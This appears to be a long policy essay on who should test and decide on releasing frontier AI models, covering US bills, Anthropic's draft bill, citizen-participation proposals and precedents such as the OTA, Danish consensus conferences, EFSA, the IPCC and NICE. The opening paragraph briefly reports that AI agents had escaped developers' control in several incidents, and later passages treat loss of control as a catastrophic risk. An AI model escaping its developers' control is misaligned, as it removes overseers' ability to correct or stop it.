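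Embedded evaluators could watch a company's safety practices between releases. A test just before release comes too late for anything that goes wrong during development, and AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, had by then escaped their developers' control in several incidents. But the company grants the evaluators access and can revoke it after an unwelcome report, unless a law or contract prevents this. Evaluators who share an office with the staff they are judging may also come to see things as the staff do. The evaluators could only observe and report, so the company would still decide whether to train or release a model.

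### Who could stop a release

Two American proposals from the autumn of 2026 would let the government stop a model. The first is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other officials. The NSA, an electronic intelligence agency, would then review each model for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would have to provide access to the model before its first release and after any substantial modification, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

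The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. After that, the developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

This default protects developers from an agency that never finishes, but it also lets models through unjudged when the agency has too few staff. If the clock starts before the developer has handed over everything the reviewers need, the developer could gain from cooperating slowly. The opposite default, under which silence means refusal, would give the agency little reason to hurry. Either way, the legislators who fund the NSA's reviewers would indirectly affect how much risk the country accepts.

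Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) notes that he is also the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that deals with the NSA. His bill would therefore enlarge the role of an agency he helps to oversee, although Commerce already has a testing body, CAISI. In the same statement, he says the president's voluntary scheme for early access lacks "real teeth". The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

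A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed broader tests. It would have required the Energy Department to test any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with daily fines for developers who refused. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the tests would have covered serious erosions of civil liberties and competition as well as weapons and loss of control. Reviewers at an intelligence agency are unlikely to look for harms to civil liberties or competition, and the NSA bill does not require them to.

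The other proposal, Anthropic's draft bill, would require the outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk they found within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Only Commerce could act on the report, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other department, agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The judge would hear the case only if the evaluators reported the risk and Commerce chose to act on it.

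The draft also requires a foreseeable and imminent threat, either of damage above $1 billion or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause must be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A cyberattack that closed one hospital's emergency department would probably fall short. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observes that no incident disclosed by a leading AI company has yet done damage on this scale. A case could still be brought, because the rule concerns future harm, but the judge would have no earlier example for comparison.

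Writing the numbers into law would at least let Congress set part of the risk tolerance openly. But the numbers cover only how bad the harm must be. To decide how likely it must be, a judge would have only the words "foreseeable" and "imminent" as guidance. If a model had a 1 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people within a month, two judges could read those words and reach opposite decisions.

The June framework had offered lawmakers stronger options. Anthropic listed several failings that could lead an agency to act, such as an evaluator having too little time or access to do the job. One possible remedy was to bar the developer from releasing further models until it fixed this. Going through a court was one of several optional safeguards against an overbearing agency. The draft makes that step compulsory and, according to the news reports, permits a block only for an imminent catastrophe.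 A company that gave its evaluator poor access might therefore face a penalty but would not have to stop its releases.

Anthropic has several interests here. The law would regulate it, and Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reported that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says that sudden government export restrictions stopped access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June, and that access resumed on 1 July. A rule that only a judge can suspend a model would obviously appeal to a company that had lost more than two weeks of sales of its best products. It might still be a good rule, since a government that can shut down a model without a hearing can also punish a company it dislikes.

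Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier companies had gone, but he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in the House that summer. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The News International adds that it would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Anthropic's text was still a private draft in early November, when Baker Botts described it as one of several competing proposals.

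### Where the public comes in

One of the seven proposals is mainly about the public's part in these decisions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) recommends public input into the evaluations that determine whether a company releases a system. People outside the company would help design the tests, set "red lines" (results that should prevent a release), and shape the company's own policy on when to stop. It also recommends that government testing institutes make civic engagement a core function and plan for it when they are founded.

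Two further ideas apply after release. "Evaluation juries" would decide on a proportionate response to a serious incident, and AI companies would have permanent stakeholder councils to represent the collective interest. Some council members might come from a broad sample of the population, while others would volunteer or qualify through expertise. The models for these councils were Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, and a permanent citizens' council in Belgium.

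It is less clear how much power any of them would have. Input into a test is only consultation if the developer can ignore the result. A jury that "determines" the response sounds binding, but the roadmap does not say who would have to carry out its verdict, or whether a company would have to answer its council. The Collective Intelligence Project itself considers public input necessary but not sufficient, and also wants changes in who owns and funds AI.

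The organisation depends on grants from funders including the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network, and has run public input exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would probably get more work if others followed its advice. It helped the UK institute set up its work on societal effects and democracy, so part of the roadmap was already under way when the roadmap was published. The proposals on release have made less progress, and developers still make most release decisions themselves.

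The table lists who would hold each role in each proposal. Its last column shows how much power the public would have, using the four degrees from being informed to binding the decider.

| Proposal | Government | Industry | Civil society | Public power over the risk decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark's taskforce (2023) | Chooses and runs tests, pays for them | Gives access, decides on release | Outside experts suggest tests | Informed |
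| International consortium (2023) | Regulators deal with the consortium | Joins as members, gives access | Non-profit evaluators join and test | No place among the members |
| Sentinel (2023) | Tests, pays and helps to regulate | Gives code, at first voluntarily | Scientists and other experts work with it | None beyond elections |
| Collective Intelligence Project's roadmap (2024) | Institutes involve citizens in evaluation | Takes public input before release, hosts councils | Runs the procedures, helps to monitor effects | Consulted on release; juries might bind after an incident |
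| American AI Security Act (2026) | Commerce writes rules, the NSA tests and can hold up a release | Must give access and follow recommendations | May advise developers on tests | None over a particular model |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | Commerce registers evaluators and can go to court; a judge decides | Tests, publishes, may pay evaluators | Non-profit evaluators could register | Informed |
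| Embedded evaluators (2026) | No part in the first step | Gives access, keeps the decision | Outside evaluators monitor practices | Informed, if the evaluators can publish |

The public could have some influence over the general rules. American agencies normally have to publish draft regulations, take comments and answer the significant ones, so Commerce's rules under the American AI Security Act might go through this procedure. That comes close to advice with a duty to reply. But the procedure would end before the NSA saw a particular model, and the NSA would have to keep much of its review secret. Anthropic also suggests that an agency should take views from industry, academics and civil society at least once a year when it reviews which developers the law covers. A group that objected to a specific release could cite the published reports, but would have no formal way to get its objection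 considered.

State legislatures give the public another way to influence decisions on AI risk, and Anthropic's draft would narrow it by overriding some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June the company urged Congress not to displace state law without a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. It is doubtful that the October draft meets that standard, because it would make stopping a model much harder than some of the June options would. Companies that operate in many states would prefer one set of rules, and a national law would protect people in states that have no such laws. But a state whose voters wanted a lower risk tolerance could no longer act on that preference in the areas the draft overrides.

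Organised groups can sometimes comment on a bill before the public sees it. In the autumn of 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. Semafor reported that AI companies and public advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff comments on the unpublished text. Companies can also approach congressional leaders directly. OpenAI called its proposal for a federal law "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", and Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that it came out in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

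## Precedents that assess technology but leave the decision to others

None of these seven designs has operated as a whole, but public bodies have assessed other technologies for politicians for about fifty years. Four of them left the decision to others, as the UK did when it founded its AI institute. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote reports for Congress until 1995. The Danish Board of Technology brought small groups of citizens together to question experts and advise politicians. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses food risks for the European Union, and the IPCC summarises climate research for governments. None had to test a private company's unreleased product within weeks, so their histories are better evidence about trust, money and influence than about testing.

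The table puts the five questions to each of them. The Danish column describes the Board before it lost its public funding.

| | OTA | Danish Board | EFSA | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions? | Committee chairs in Congress, subject to a board split evenly between the parties | The Board picks the subject, a lay panel writes the questions | Mainly the European Commission, but also the European Parliament, member states and EFSA itself | Member governments, with scientists' advice |
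| Who does the technical work? | Staff and contractors, mostly from existing research | Experts who answer the panel | Scientists who assess the evidence | Scientists who assess published research |
| Who pays and grants access? | Congress pays, federal agencies must supply information | The Danish state pays | The EU pays, companies supply data on products that need approval | Governments pay, most of the research is public |
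| How does the public take part? | Interested groups sit on advisory panels | Lay people question experts and write a report | EFSA informs people and hears views | Through governments |
| Who decides? | Congress | Parliament and ministers | The Commission and member states | Each government |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the OTA largely because it no longer trusted the experts who worked for the president. Keiper (2005) recounts in *Science and Congress* that the Johnson administration had misled Congress about Vietnam, and that members had to vote on missile defences and supersonic aircraft using figures from the agencies that wanted to build them. Charles Mosher, a Republican, told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Clark has much the same worry about officials who have to believe whatever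 the AI industry's engineers tell them.

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* put the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) under a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, with a chair that alternated between the chambers. The board appointed the director for six years. It could also summon witnesses and documents, though Keiper thinks it never used that power. Federal agencies had to give the OTA any information it asked for, but the Act barred it from running its own laboratories or test facilities.

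Board members fought over control of the office even though each party had equal numbers on the board. In the early years, several members placed their own staff in the office. Its first director resigned in May 1977. A week later a Republican left the board, complaining that its chairman, the Democratic senator Edward Kennedy, had turned it into a "one-man operation", which Kennedy denied. The next director, Russell Peterson, took over hiring from the board, although he said a senator had threatened to halve the budget if he did.

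Peterson had less success when he tried to set the agenda. He asked more than 5,000 outsiders for ideas and drew up a list of long-range studies, including one on population growth. The list mentioned contraception, which angered Senator Orrin Hatch, and Peterson resigned early in 1979. His successor, John Gibbons, kept the office's work close to what Congress requested. An AI centre could copy the balanced board, but its director would still need the sole right to hire, and somebody would have to protect the studies that no politician wants.

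A full assessment took one to two years, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*. Usually a committee's chair and its senior member from the other party requested it together, and the office's board decided whether to go ahead. Staff then assembled an advisory panel of experts and people from groups with an interest in the result. For a 1993 study of the drug industry's costs, the panel included company officials, activists and economists. A panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. The office did not seek consensus among the members and was solely responsible for the conclusions. The board reviewed each report before publication.

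People still disagree about whether this counted as public participation. The Congressional Research Service report *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes a former staff member who called the charge that citizens had no part "outrageous", and a study that faulted the office for never developing a way to gather the informed views of lay people. They can both be right, because the panels were full of outsiders, but most of them spoke for organised groups or had relevant expertise, and someone without an organisation behind them was unlikely to get a seat.

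Congress gave the office $2 million in its first year of funding and $21.3 million in 1995, when it employed about 200 people. It produced about 750 publications in all, from book-length assessments to workshop proceedings. Some had visible effects. In 1983 the office found no scientific validity in using lie detectors to screen personnel, and five years later Congress strictly limited their use by employers. Keiper also reports that Congress saved several hundred million dollars, more than ten times what the office cost in a year, on new computers for the Social Security Administration by working from options in a 1994 report.

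The lie-detector study involved no original research, since the staff could read what scientists had already published. An AI centre can't work that way before a release, because nobody outside the developer has studied the model yet. The OTA's record therefore provides little evidence on whether one organisation can produce new evidence under time pressure and stay neutral.

### Options instead of recommendations

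The OTA usually gave Congress a list of policy options without saying which was best. Keiper argues that only this approach could keep it on good terms with both parties. The OTA is also the nearest thing to a long trial of Pielke's honest broker. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber links experts' political behaviour to the structure of the institution they serve. The OTA had good reason to be neutral because it depended on members of both parties in both chambers, whereas a centre inside one minister's department has less reason to be.

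The Office of Technology Assessment was less strict about avoiding recommendations and bias than its reputation suggests. For *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), five staff members reviewed 18 of the office's reports, two from each of its nine programmes. To their surprise, seven contained explicit or implicit recommendations, which staff widely but wrongly believed the Act prohibited. The reviewers also found problematic lapses of objectivity, some major and some minor, in seven reports. Few of the 18 offered any option that would reduce the federal government's role, and a reader who distrusts government could reasonably see that as bias, even if nobody had intended it.

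The OTA analysed problems better than it analysed solutions. Eight reports had little or no discussion of what their options would cost, how well they would work or what side effects they might have. When the reviewers asked how project teams had come up with options, the most common answers were brainstorming and the project director "sitting and thinking". Programme managers had chosen the reports for the sample, so a random selection might have looked worse. A public panel briefed by an AI centre would need a careful comparison of its options, which was the kind of work the OTA was weakest at.

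Listing options also gave the office little protection when the facts themselves were politically charged. In April 1984 it published a background paper on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. A physicist had written the paper under contract, without the usual advisory panel. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of the office of trying to discredit the plan. Three analysts reviewed the paper at Gibbons's request and commended it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. Testers who found that a government's favourite AI system was unsafe could expect similar accusations, and they would find it harder to defend themselves if they had skipped part of their normal procedure.

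### Why Congress stopped funding the OTA

Republicans, who had promised to shrink the government, won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections. The following year they ended the OTA's funding, except for money to close it down, but did not repeal the 1972 Act. The closure has at least four competing explanations.

The official reason was duplication. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of the OTA's budget, admitted that the office had done a good job but said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) could do the same work. Neither did it on a similar scale. The GAO completed 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, while the OTA, once established, had published 20 to 30 reports a year.

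Saving money is a better explanation, and the scholarly overview *Technology Assessment in the USA* calls the OTA a victim of widespread budget cuts. But Congress rejected a plan, supported by the Republican Henry Hyde, to move most of the OTA's staff into the Congressional Research Service and cut its budget from $22 million to $15 million. The plan failed partly because senators feared that a merger would damage the Research Service. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the OTA was the first of several agencies that Republicans wanted to eliminate. Someone who wants to show that government can shrink probably gains more from closing an agency than from trimming one.

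Critics also called the office slow and biased. The average report took 24 months, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that many arrived well after Congress had decided. The suspicion of bias went back to the Kennedy dispute and the missile paper. These complaints may explain why few members of the new majority objected to closing the office in 1995. They do not explain the timing, because Congress had heard both since the 1970s and 1980s and had kept funding the office.

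*The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), an essay in the libertarian Cato Institute's online magazine Cato Unbound, attributes the OTA's closure to its neutrality. By avoiding controversy, the office had made few enemies but had also won no group of supporters who would fight for it. The historian Gregory Kunkle had warned in 1995 that it risked "becoming invisible". The essay suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with the backing of one party. That is doubtful, at least for 1995, because critics had mostly accused the office of favouring the Democrats, who had just lost the election. The OTA also lacked defenders because the House never appointed its six members to the board after that election.

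The essay also takes up a more useful point from Bimber, that the OTA had a less formal role in making policy than its sister agencies. Congress could pass a law about technology without asking for an assessment, so it could do without the OTA. An AI centre would be harder to close if the law required its report before a decision about a model. But its testers would then face more pressure over the report's findings, as opponents of a hub argue.

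### How a Danish consensus conference works

The Danish Parliament set up its Board of Technology in 1986 to encourage debate about technology and give independent advice (Heierbacher, *The Danish Board of Technology*). The science minister appointed 4 of its 11 members and various organisations nominated the rest. Its best-known method, the consensus conference, gave a central role to the people the OTA had mostly left out.

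The Board began a conference by choosing 12 to 16 lay volunteers. It looked for people of different ages, backgrounds and occupations who had no professional stake in the subject. A group this small can be varied, but it cannot statistically represent the population. If a tenth of Danes hold some view, a panel of 14 people drawn at random has a 23 per cent chance (0.9 to the power of 14) of including nobody who holds it.

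The panel then prepared over two weekends by learning the basics of the subject and writing the questions they wanted experts to answer. Andersen and Jæger (1999), in *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences*, stress that the citizens set the agenda for the conference. In an ordinary consultation, officials write the questions and people can only respond. The Board still chose the subject, so a panel asked about gene therapy could not decide to discuss hospital funding instead.

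The conference was open to the public and, according to Participedia, lasted four days. Experts and representatives of interested groups gave their answers, and the panel questioned them further. The panel then withdrew to write its report. *The Danish Consensus Conference* explains that members discussed the text until they agreed, rather than voting or bargaining over it. They then presented the report in public. In the usual format, the experts could then correct factual mistakes but not change the conclusions.

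Seeking consensus gives a report more weight with politicians, who cannot dismiss it as the view of a narrow majority. But it also puts pressure on anybody who disagrees, and may lead to wording vague enough for everyone to accept. If a panel were asked how many serious harms a year to tolerate from an AI model, a minister might learn more from a 9 to 5 split than from an agreed sentence about "appropriate caution".

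### What the conferences changed

The first of these conferences on biotechnology, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament later decided that a research programme would not fund work on animal genes. Admirers of the method like this example, but the order of events does not prove that the panel caused the decision. Politicians who already had doubts about altering animals may have welcomed a report that supported their view.

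*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) looked for effects more systematically, using a questionnaire to members of the Danish Parliament, long interviews with some of them, and an opinion poll on whether the public had heard of the conferences. Joss concluded that participation should support elected institutions' own assessment of technology, not replace it. He also thought it was more likely to be effective where civil society was strong and articulate, presumably because a panel's report has little effect unless somebody keeps raising it. Politicians who say in a survey that a conference influenced them can't know how they would have voted without it.

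There was still little research on the method when the Board was more than 15 years old. Blok (2007), in *Experts on public trial*, studied a May 2003 conference on the use of economics in environmental policy. He noted that people regularly called citizen deliberation on technology a hallmark of Danish democracy, but few researchers had asked how the Board's projects worked in practice.

The panels count as "consulted" on the scale of four degrees of public power. Their reports were meant to inform politicians and the public, and Parliament did not have to act on them. An AI centre could use the same procedure and add a duty to reply.

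The centre would also have to change the timetable. The eight days of meetings, made up of two weekends and a four-day conference, would fit into the 30 days that the American AI Security Act would allow the NSA. Recruiting people, finding experts and preparing reading material would not fit as well, so the centre would have to keep a trained panel ready. The Danish panels also discussed whole fields, such as gene therapy and the treatment of childlessness, where most of the evidence was public. They therefore offer more support for asking citizens to set a general risk tolerance than for asking them to judge one model from secret tests.

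### How the Danish Board lost its public funding

For 25 years the Board received an annual subsidy and reported to a parliamentary committee. A law of November 2011 abolished the Board, and in June 2012 a non-profit foundation of almost the same name took over its work. The *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of such bodies, describes the foundation as a corporate foundation, which in Denmark means one that is funded by commercial income and spends it on the common good.

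The foundation still aimed to advise Parliament, but EPTA notes that it chose its audience separately for each subject, and that this often, but not always, included Parliament. The change of income also affects who sets the questions. An organisation funded by projects needs clients to commission them, and a company or ministry is unlikely to pay for a public inquiry into its own plans. If an AI centre's public panel had to find clients, the obvious ones would be the developers with the most money.

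Legislators stopped funding both the OTA, which gave ordinary citizens almost no part in its work, and the Danish Board, which was famous for involving them. Public participation evidently does not guarantee a budget. Two cases cannot show whether it helps, although the Danish Board found a way to continue. Neither case supports any expectation that citizens' panels would protect a hub's testers from politicians.

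### Food safety in Europe

The European Union founded EFSA in 2002 after several food scandals, above all BSE (mad cow disease) in British cattle and dioxin contamination in Belgium. According to DTU National Food Institute's *The European Food Safety Authority EFSA*, the scandals had shown that the people who assess a risk should not also be responsible for managing it. The EU funds EFSA, but it works independently of the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states. EFSA advises and the Commission decides what to do, as BioCentury's *Using science to assess food risk* explained when Parliament approved the plan.

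CORDIS's *Establishment of EU agency* calls the Commission EFSA's main "customer", but the European Parliament and member states can also ask EFSA scientific questions, and EFSA can start assessments on its own initiative. Peterson wanted much the same freedom for the OTA. An assessor that has several customers and can choose some of its own work is less likely to miss a risk that one minister would rather not hear about.

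EFSA's first opinion, in July 2003, shows which part of a dispute a separate scientific body can settle. Austria wanted to forbid its farmers to plant genetically modified crops and, according to European Sources Online, EFSA found that Austria lacked the scientific evidence to justify this. Such an opinion can answer a claim that the crops are unsafe, but politicians still have to deal with farmers who fear losing their organic customers and voters who don't want the crops.

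EFSA wrote that separating the two tasks had "transformed the safety of Europe's food", in an article reprinted in Food Safety News' *Risk Assessment vs. Risk Management* (2014). But Wageningen University's *European Union level* lists the separation as one of several major changes after BSE, along with a new approach covering food from farm to fork. If food did become safer, nobody can tell from the timing which change was responsible.

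Of the four bodies, EFSA comes closest to judging private products before they go on sale. A company can't get a new pesticide or food additive approved for sale in the EU without submitting studies for EFSA's scientists to review. EFSA's independence therefore rests partly on a legal power over market access that Britain's AI institute was not given. EFSA's reviewers also work mostly from documents, while an AI tester has to attack the product to see whether the safeguards hold.

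### Approving climate science line by line

In an IPCC assessment, scientists write long chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Governments accept the chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view without discussing them line by line, but they approve the summary only after going through it line by line with the scientists (IPCC, 2024). If the approved summary no longer matches the chapters, the scientists can change the chapters to match, but the IPCC has to list the changes in writing.

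Governments take the approval session seriously because it is their last chance to influence the wording, and, as *The Politics of Approval* observes, sentences from the summary end up in ministers' speeches, news reports and climate negotiations. Bomzan (2022), in *IPCC*, describes how approving a 35-page summary on the impacts of climate change took from 14 to 27 February, or about two and a half pages a day. Rich and poor countries argued at length over the term "losses and damages", which matters to those who may have to pay for them. Delegates from 195 countries spent a week on the text of a later summary. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, drawing on the only news service allowed to watch, reported that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia had succeeded in weakening its message.

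In return for such compromises, the scientists get a text that governments have accepted and cannot easily dismiss later. Anyone who suspects that the summary is too mild can still read the full chapters. An AI centre could copy this division by publishing its test results as the testers wrote them and letting governments negotiate a separate statement about what the results mean. It should not let developers negotiate over the results. A company about to launch a product has a far more immediate interest in the wording than most governments have in a line about sea levels, and if the report required consensus, the company could delay it by refusing to agree.

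Climate scientists also have independent data. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, published by the OECD's AI observatory in 2024, reports that industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities 15, and that major developers published almost nothing about their products' effects. A panel that only reviewed published research would miss much of what matters. It would also be late if it took as long as the IPCC, which needed nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report. The article describes a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford AI Governance Initiative to divide the work between a slower United Nations process that seeks agreement among governments and a separate organisation that reports more often on extreme risks.

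## Precedents that join technical review, public input and a decision

Unlike the OTA, the Danish Board, EFSA and the IPCC, some public bodies have made decisions as well as assessing the evidence. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. The American Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) reviewed experiments in genetic engineering. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses British fertility clinics, handled a dispute over mitochondrial donation. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) licensed nuclear power stations until Congress broke it up.

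| | NICE | RAC | HFEA on mitochondrial donation | AEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions? | Ministers refer treatments, NICE chose the Citizens Council's topics | Scientists at first, then the committee | Ministers | The AEC, under pressure from Congress |
| Who does the technical work? | Companies submit evidence, academics review it | Researchers submit plans, the committee reviews them | A panel of outside experts | AEC staff, its laboratories and an outside panel |
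| Who pays and grants access? | Mostly government; companies need approval to sell to the NHS | The National Institutes of Health; researchers needed its grants | Mostly clinics' fees; clinics need a licence | Congress; companies needed a permit |
| How does the public take part? | Lay committee members, comments on drafts, a Citizens Council until 2014 | Members from outside science, open meetings | Workshops, a survey, an open consultation | Hearings on reactors, and the courts |
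| Who decides? | An appraisal committee, within limits set by ministers | The National Institutes of Health, later the Food and Drug Administration | Parliament on the law, the HFEA on each case | The AEC's commissioners |

### How NICE judges a treatment

NICE opened in 1999 after years of argument about rationing and the cost of healthcare. Its guidance affects more than £100 billion of spending a year, according to *NICE*, Atkinson and Sheard's history based on 65 interviews with people who took part.

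A company that wants the NHS to buy its new medicine sends its evidence to NICE. Academic reviewers check the trials and the cost estimates, and an independent appraisal committee discusses them. The committee publishes a draft, takes comments and makes a recommendation. If it recommends the medicine, the NHS in England must by law pay for it, normally within three months.

NICE designed this procedure around a theory called accountability for reasonableness, which holds that people who disagree about principles may still accept a decision if the process is fair. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* (Charlton, 2021) lists the theory's four conditions. The decision-maker has to publish its decisions and reasons, rely on grounds that fair-minded people would consider relevant, let people challenge a decision, and have a way to enforce the other three conditions. Organisations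 that took part in an appraisal can appeal on the grounds that NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached an unreasonable conclusion. The appeal panel can send a faulty recommendation back to the committee, but it does not write its own.

NICE gave lay people two seats on its appraisal committees from the start. At the first meeting, some academics and industry doctors objected that they saw patients all the time and knew what patients thought. One participant who disagreed told Atkinson and Sheard that a single mother of three on benefits can't drive to hospital three times a week, so the clinical data alone don't show how well a treatment will work for her. The lay members took part in the decision itself, unlike people who are only consulted, but the experts greatly outnumbered them.

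Their independence needed some care because the first four were current or former heads of charities, and drug companies often fund patient groups. In 2008, for example, Roche paid for a report on access to cancer drugs, which a cancer charity had commissioned from a lobbying firm. An AI centre would have the same problem if the civil society groups on its panel took money from developers.

Patients also put pressure on NICE from outside. Barbara Clark learned in February 2005 that she had an aggressive breast cancer, and she campaigned for the drug Herceptin. Her MP asked the government to make NICE hurry. NICE approved the drug for early-stage cancer in August 2006.

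### One appraisal in numbers

NICE compares treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they provide. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY and a year in poorer health as a fraction of one. A treatment's cost per QALY is its extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it provides.

Until 2026, NICE normally recommended a medicine that cost less than £20,000 per QALY, as DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains. Between £20,000 and £30,000 the committee also considered other factors, such as uncertainty in the evidence, and above £30,000 it did not normally count the medicine as cost-effective. In 2026 both limits rose by £5,000.

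In an invented example, patients on the current treatment live for 4 years at a quality of life of 0.6, or 2.4 QALYs. With a new drug they live for 4.5 years at 0.7, or 3.15 QALYs, a gain of 0.75. If the drug costs £24,000 more per patient, the cost per QALY gained is £32,000. (A real appraisal would also discount future costs and benefits.) The table shows how the result changes with the evidence and the price.

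| Case | Extra cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY | Old range, £20,000–£30,000 | New range, £25,000–£35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's figures | £24,000 | 0.75 | £32,000 | Above | Within |
| Patients feel better but live no longer | £24,000 | 0.40 | £60,000 | Above | Above |
| Company cuts the price by £3,000 | £21,000 | 0.75 | £28,000 | Within | Within |
| Company cuts the price by £6,000 | £18,000 | 0.75 | £24,000 | Within | Below |

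The committee still has to judge whether patients will live longer, because trials of new drugs often end too early to show it. But everyone can see how much depends on that judgement, and the company can see what price would get its drug approved.

The limit exists because the NHS has a fixed budget. Suppose £20,000 buys one QALY elsewhere in the health service. Treating 1,000 patients at £24,000 each would give them 750 QALYs, but other patients would lose 1,200.

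### Who controls the threshold

NICE had not formally raised its threshold since 1999, so inflation made it stricter every year without anyone deciding to tighten it. The threshold rose as the UK concluded a trade deal with the United States, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. NICE said the new range was meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy.

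In January 2026, NICE (2026) stated that it needed a direction from the Secretary of State to make this change, and that in a tax-funded service the elected government should decide how much to spend. For drugs that had narrowly failed under the old range, NICE planned to add £5,000 automatically to the limit its committee had chosen. If that limit had been £28,000, the drug in the example would have failed at £32,000 and then passed under the new limit of £33,000, although nothing about the drug had changed.

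NICE recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year, and turns down about seven. It expects the higher threshold to add three to five recommendations a year. If these are drugs it would otherwise have refused, one ministerial decision will reverse about half of its refusals. The arrangement at least makes clear who is responsible, because ministers set the limit in public and the committee applies it. An AI centre could apply a risk tolerance set by Parliament in the same way, but its testers could not stop politicians from relaxing it to attract investment.

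An agency can also publish a limit without making its exceptions clear. In 2021, Charlton identified several rules that let NICE exceed its usual limit, including by paying £50,000 per QALY for some treatments that prolonged the lives of terminally ill people, and £100,000 to £300,000 for some highly specialised treatments. NICE barely mentioned these rules in the statement of principles it adopted in 2020. Charlton concluded that NICE did not meet its own standard for fair decision-making, because it did not properly explain the grounds for its decisions. She also argued that the exceptions made it more likely that other patients would lose more health than a new drug provided.

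### The Citizens Council

NICE set up a Citizens Council in 2002 to advise it on such value judgements. It planned to pay 30 members of the public £150 a day to discuss general issues at two three-day meetings a year. They would have no say on individual treatments. Gulland (2002), in *NICE proposals for citizens council condemned by patients*, reported that the head of the Patients Association considered the council a token gesture.

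NICE set the questions for its Citizens Council, whereas panels in a Danish consensus conference wrote their own. iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016) explains that most topics came from NICE's advisory bodies, which had faced a value judgement while preparing guidance. The Council heard from experts and discussed the question. NICE then published a report for comment before its board discussed it.

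One question for the Council was whether NICE should take a patient's age into account. The economist Alan Williams told members that NICE had to discriminate against the old if it wanted to make people's lifetime health more equal. He estimated that he convinced about a third of them. NICE's social value judgements came to include valuing the lives of people of all ages equally.

It is hard to find a decision that the Council changed. Anthony Culyer, who sat on NICE's board, told Atkinson and Sheard, "I don't think we ever changed very much". He thought the Council was very expensive and mainly useful for reassuring the board that it already had the right approach. Nicholas Timmins, then public policy editor of the Financial Times, thought it had been useful in the early years as a check on whether the public would accept principles that clever people had worked out in a room. But if the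 board always passed this check, that may only be because it asked questions too general to produce a surprise. The Council's reports were often mild summaries of views that members had not reconciled, so they gave managers little to act on.

The Open University researchers who studied the Council also found that its four members from ethnic minorities spoke significantly less than the average member. A panel whose membership matches the population can still hear much more from some people than from others.

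The Council stopped meeting in 2014, although NICE never formally abolished it. Atkinson and Sheard found no clear reason. Key staff had left, and the Labour politicians who liked citizens' juries were out of office. Peter Littlejohns, one of the Council's organisers, thought it had run out of general issues to discuss, but Culyer disagreed. iDSI reported that NICE was using the Council's last report, on fairness and efficiency, to update its social value judgements. Yet NICE did not replace its 2008 document on these judgements until 2020, and Charlton found that the replacement took much of its content from the old one.

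In 2019 NICE started a similar programme, NICE Listens, which brings people together to discuss a particular subject instead of keeping a standing council. For the programme's first topic, health inequalities, NICE commissioned a research agency to hold workshops with 28 members of the public in late 2021.

### Public review of genetic experiments

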